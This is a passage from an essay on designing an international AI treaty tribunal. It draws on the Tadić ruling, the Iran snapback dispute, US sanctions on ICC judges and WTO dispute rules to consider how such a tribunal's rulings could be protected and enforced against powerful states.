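The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined a Security Council decision more directly. The Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant tried there, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court.

The trial judges held that they could not consider whether the tribunal had been lawfully created. In October 1995 the appeal judges held that they had to, because any court must be able to decide whether it has authority over the person in front of it. They accepted that the Security Council has wide discretion in judging what threatens the peace, but wrote that the UN Charter does not leave it "unbound by law". They then upheld the tribunal's creation because the open-ended list of measures in Article 41 could include a court and the tribunal's rules guaranteed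 a fair trial.

The appeal judges had an interest in ruling against Tadić, since a ruling for him would have abolished their jobs. But the Council would have found such a ruling hard to ignore, because it could not get a conviction from judges who refused to sit. An AI tribunal would have similar power if the enforcement body could not finish its work without the tribunal. The treaty could, for example, give the tribunal custody of seized chips, so that nobody could destroy them until the judges released them.

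Even a clear judgment can fail if no one can make a powerful state comply. In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The UN Charter lets the winner of an ICJ case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto enforcement. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the compensation claim in 1991.

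### Iran: two versions of the law

The dispute over UN sanctions on Iran is an example of major powers disagreeing about whether an enforcement measure is in force, with no judge to decide. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's earlier sanctions but provided a way to restore them, known as snapback. A participant could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, a single government could bring the sanctions back.

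France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, after Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. China and Russia replied that the notice was void because the three governments had broken their own commitments and not completed the agreement's dispute procedure. The three said they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had given them no reason to stop.

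On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Chinese and Russian proposal to delay their return by six months also received four. The three European governments and the United States treated the sanctions as restored from the end of September. China, Russia and Iran disputed this and maintained that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October.

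In 2020 the United States had tried to use the same procedure two years after leaving the agreement. Most Council members said it no longer could, and the sanctions did not return. The two attempts differed legally, since the three European governments had stayed in the agreement. But in both years the outcome depended on how many governments accepted the notice, because nobody had the authority to settle what the resolution meant. The General Assembly could have voted by majority to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but it appears not to have done so.

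A bank in Frankfurt has to freeze the account of an Iranian company on the restored list, while a bank in Shanghai may regard the listing as void. A similar disagreement under an AI regime could be more dangerous. If the United States and China, the first two members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, disagreed about whether an authorisation to attack was still valid, one could strike a site that the other considered protected. The treaty would therefore need to name a judge who could quickly decide whether an authorisation existed, even if it let governments decide whether to grant one.

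### Sanctions on the judges

A government can also put pressure on judges. On 20 August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on four officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. One was Judge Kimberly Prost, who had handled Kadi's petition and whom WorldECR's *US sanctions ICC judges* (2025) identified as the former UN Ombudsperson. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which had listed Kadi in 2001, added her to its sanctions list.

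The State Department said it sanctioned the judge because she had ruled to authorise an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, which the court later dropped, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). In *Imposing Further Sanctions In Response To The ICC’s Ongoing Threat* (2025), Secretary of State Rubio objected that the court had pursued Americans and Israelis without their countries' consent. Neither country is a member, but the court also claims jurisdiction over crimes that non-members' nationals commit on a member's territory. Whether a treaty can give a court that power is a serious legal question. Washington could contest it in argument, but it penalised individual judges for how they had answered it. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICC condemns ‘flagrant attack’ on independence* (2025) reported that the court called the sanctions "a flagrant attack" on its independence.

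The measures reach well beyond the United States, since banks anywhere are expected to comply if they have American ties or handle dollars (Psaledakis, 2026, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*). In June 2026 Prost and two other judges, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin, sued the administration. In their complaint, *Prost v. Trump* (2026), they say they can no longer use credit cards, bank services, or common online platforms such as Google and Amazon, and that some of them cannot get health insurance. Anyone who breaks the prohibitions faces up to twenty years in prison, which the judges argue also stops people from submitting evidence and legal argument in cases before them.

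The judges claim a violation of their right to due process under the US Constitution and say the president exceeded his emergency powers. The Treasury decides requests for removal from its own list, and Prost has no equivalent of her old office to turn to, so an American court is her only independent reviewer.

The ICC already gives its judges the standard protection against pressure, a single nine-year term, so none has to please a government to win another. The fixed term did not protect their bank accounts from US sanctions. By June 2026 the United States had sanctioned eight of the eighteen judges. In August it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). That brought the total to at least nine, or half the bench. The three judges who sued say they have resisted the pressure, but an outsider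 cannot tell whether it has affected anyone's decisions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). The Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes Rubio as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." He reminded allies that they relied on American troops to defend them and told them to rein in the court. The court's staff had prepared for months by replacing Microsoft software with open-source programs and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance. An AI tribunal would be more vulnerable to sanctions because it would also need computers and engineers to check what a suspect's chips had done, and many of its suppliers might be companies in the countries it was judging.

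American courts have provided some relief. On 23 November 2026 a federal judge barred the administration from punishing Americans who share evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). But the ruling relied on Americans' right to free speech, which helps those who send evidence more than the foreign judges who receive it.

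### Giving the tribunal something to withhold

The most direct way to recreate Kadi's leverage would be to make enforcement physically impossible without the tribunal's consent. Launching the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1958 to 1963 required a British officer and an American officer, each with a separate key. An AI treaty could likewise split the electronic key for disabling chips among several authorities, including the tribunal.

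The number of consents required matters as much as the number of authorities. Suppose, using invented figures, that three authorities vote on whether to destroy a site. Each wrongly approves destroying 10% of innocent sites and wrongly refuses to destroy 10% of guilty ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Consent needed | Innocent sites destroyed | Real projects spared | Innocent sites destroyed if one authority always approves | Real projects spared if one authority always refuses |
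|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority acting alone | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% | 1% | 100% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |

Requiring all three authorities to approve protects innocent operators best, even if the enforcer has bullied one into approving everything. But it lets a guilty developer escape by winning over just one. The two-of-three rule limits the damage in both cases, though one compromised authority still makes mistakes almost seven times as common. Sanctions on judges could therefore do considerable harm even if they changed only one vote.

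Split keys cannot ground a state's own bombers, so the tribunal would also need orders that take effect without the enforcer's agreement.

#### Orders that stand by default

The treaty could protect a tribunal's orders with reverse consensus, the rule that protects the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has used the same rule for its rulings on trade disputes between governments. Governments that lost could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The United States accused that body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. After that, a losing government could stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body could not hear. The EU and a group of other members responded by setting up their own appeals system.

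Even when the posts are filled, reverse consensus makes an order legally binding but doesn't ensure that the losing country obeys it. Trade law also lets the winner raise tariffs on a country that refuses to comply. An AI treaty could automatically penalize a member that defies a tribunal's order, for example by suspending its vote or its access to other members' intelligence.

#### Powers that expire

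Any member with a veto can preserve an enforcement power that continues until governments end it, which is how the United States and Britain could keep the embargo on Iraq in place through the 1990s. If the power instead expires unless governments renew it, a member with a veto can block renewal when it is unhappy with how the body treats court rulings.

Finke considers a similar expiry date for the limits on AI development. Its great advantage is that everyone can tell when it has arrived. But developers who expect the limits to end could prepare to expand as soon as they do, and companies would know exactly when to lobby. A treaty could reduce that risk by letting only the power to destroy equipment expire and keeping the limits, the inspections and the power to order a pause. A state sheltering a covert project might still block renewal of the power to destroy equipment, but inspectors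 could keep watching the project.

Even a resolution's expiry date can lead to a legal dispute, as happened with Resolution 2231. Expiry also does little to restrain a government that would attack without a mandate.

#### Money and tenure

Judges on an AI tribunal would need single terms, as at the ICC, and a budget that members pay several years in advance. They would also need protections the ICC lacks, such as a promise by every member not to penalise them for their rulings, and bank accounts and computer services that no single government could shut off.

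The ICC's registrar has asked the EU to be ready to use its blocking mechanism, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU extended this mechanism to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. The mechanism would work better if it compensated companies for what they lost by continuing to serve the court.

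#### Courts where the machines are

Enforcement against a data centre in a cooperative country would often involve local police, an electricity company or a network operator. A national judge who could forbid them to help would be in a similar position to the judges in Kadi's case. However, the judge might also protect a guilty company that was important to the national economy. The treaty could limit this risk by allowing national courts to suspend a measure for only a few days while they referred the case to the tribunal.

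National courts may be able to rule on the help their government gives a foreign military, even when that military carries out an attack alone. In 2019 a German appeal court told the government to check whether American drone strikes in Yemen that relied on the Ramstein air base in Germany complied with international law. Higher courts ruled for the government, although the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in July 2025 that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if the case is closely enough connected with Germany and there is a serious danger of systematic violations. Judges who apply that principle could make a government withhold a base or a communications link from an enforcer that disregards the law.

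### When a state believes its survival is at stake

Sceptics would reply that all these devices fail when they matter most, because a government that thinks a rival's project could destroy it will not accept defeat in a war to avoid a court ruling against it. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, said in 1963: "The survival of states is not a matter of law." In 1996 the ICJ declined to say whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's very survival were at stake. The judges were evenly divided, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

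Finke concedes much of this. If signatories cannot halt each other's AI development through shared control of the hardware, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply. A signatory could also withdraw. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, because signatories need to be able to respond if an outsider catches up. A tribunal could therefore lose its authority over a state before a long case ended, unless the treaty allowed pending cases to continue after withdrawal.

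The missile crisis also provides part of the answer. Acheson had argued for an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and sought support from the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, which gave its support the day before the blockade took effect. He would probably have gone ahead without it, and a friendly political body is no substitute for a court. But even though he feared nuclear war, he took time to seek outside approval because he wanted other countries' support for whatever came next.

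An AI enforcer would need such support for years. It could destroy one data centre on its own, but it would need chip records, inspectors' access and foreign informants to find the next one. The most advanced chips depend heavily on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and on factories in Taiwan. If the Netherlands refused to share its records with an enforcer that ignored the tribunal, the enforcer could not easily replace them. But allies would have to be willing to refuse, and American pressure over the ICC shows how much they might risk by doing so.

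A government may also comply in part while denying that it has to. In September 2013 Russia seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and the thirty people on board after a protest at an oil platform. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered their release on bail that November, in a case Russia boycotted. Russia soon freed them under its own amnesty, though the approaching Winter Olympics in Sochi may have influenced that decision more than the order did. In 2019 Russia paid the Netherlands, where the ship was registered, €2.7 million, about half of what arbitrators had awarded.

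Russia still had reasons to settle, including its trade with Europe at the time. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, and that it is uncertain whether they will. A state that could use AI to produce most of what it used to import would have less to fear from trading partners who objected when it broke a court order.
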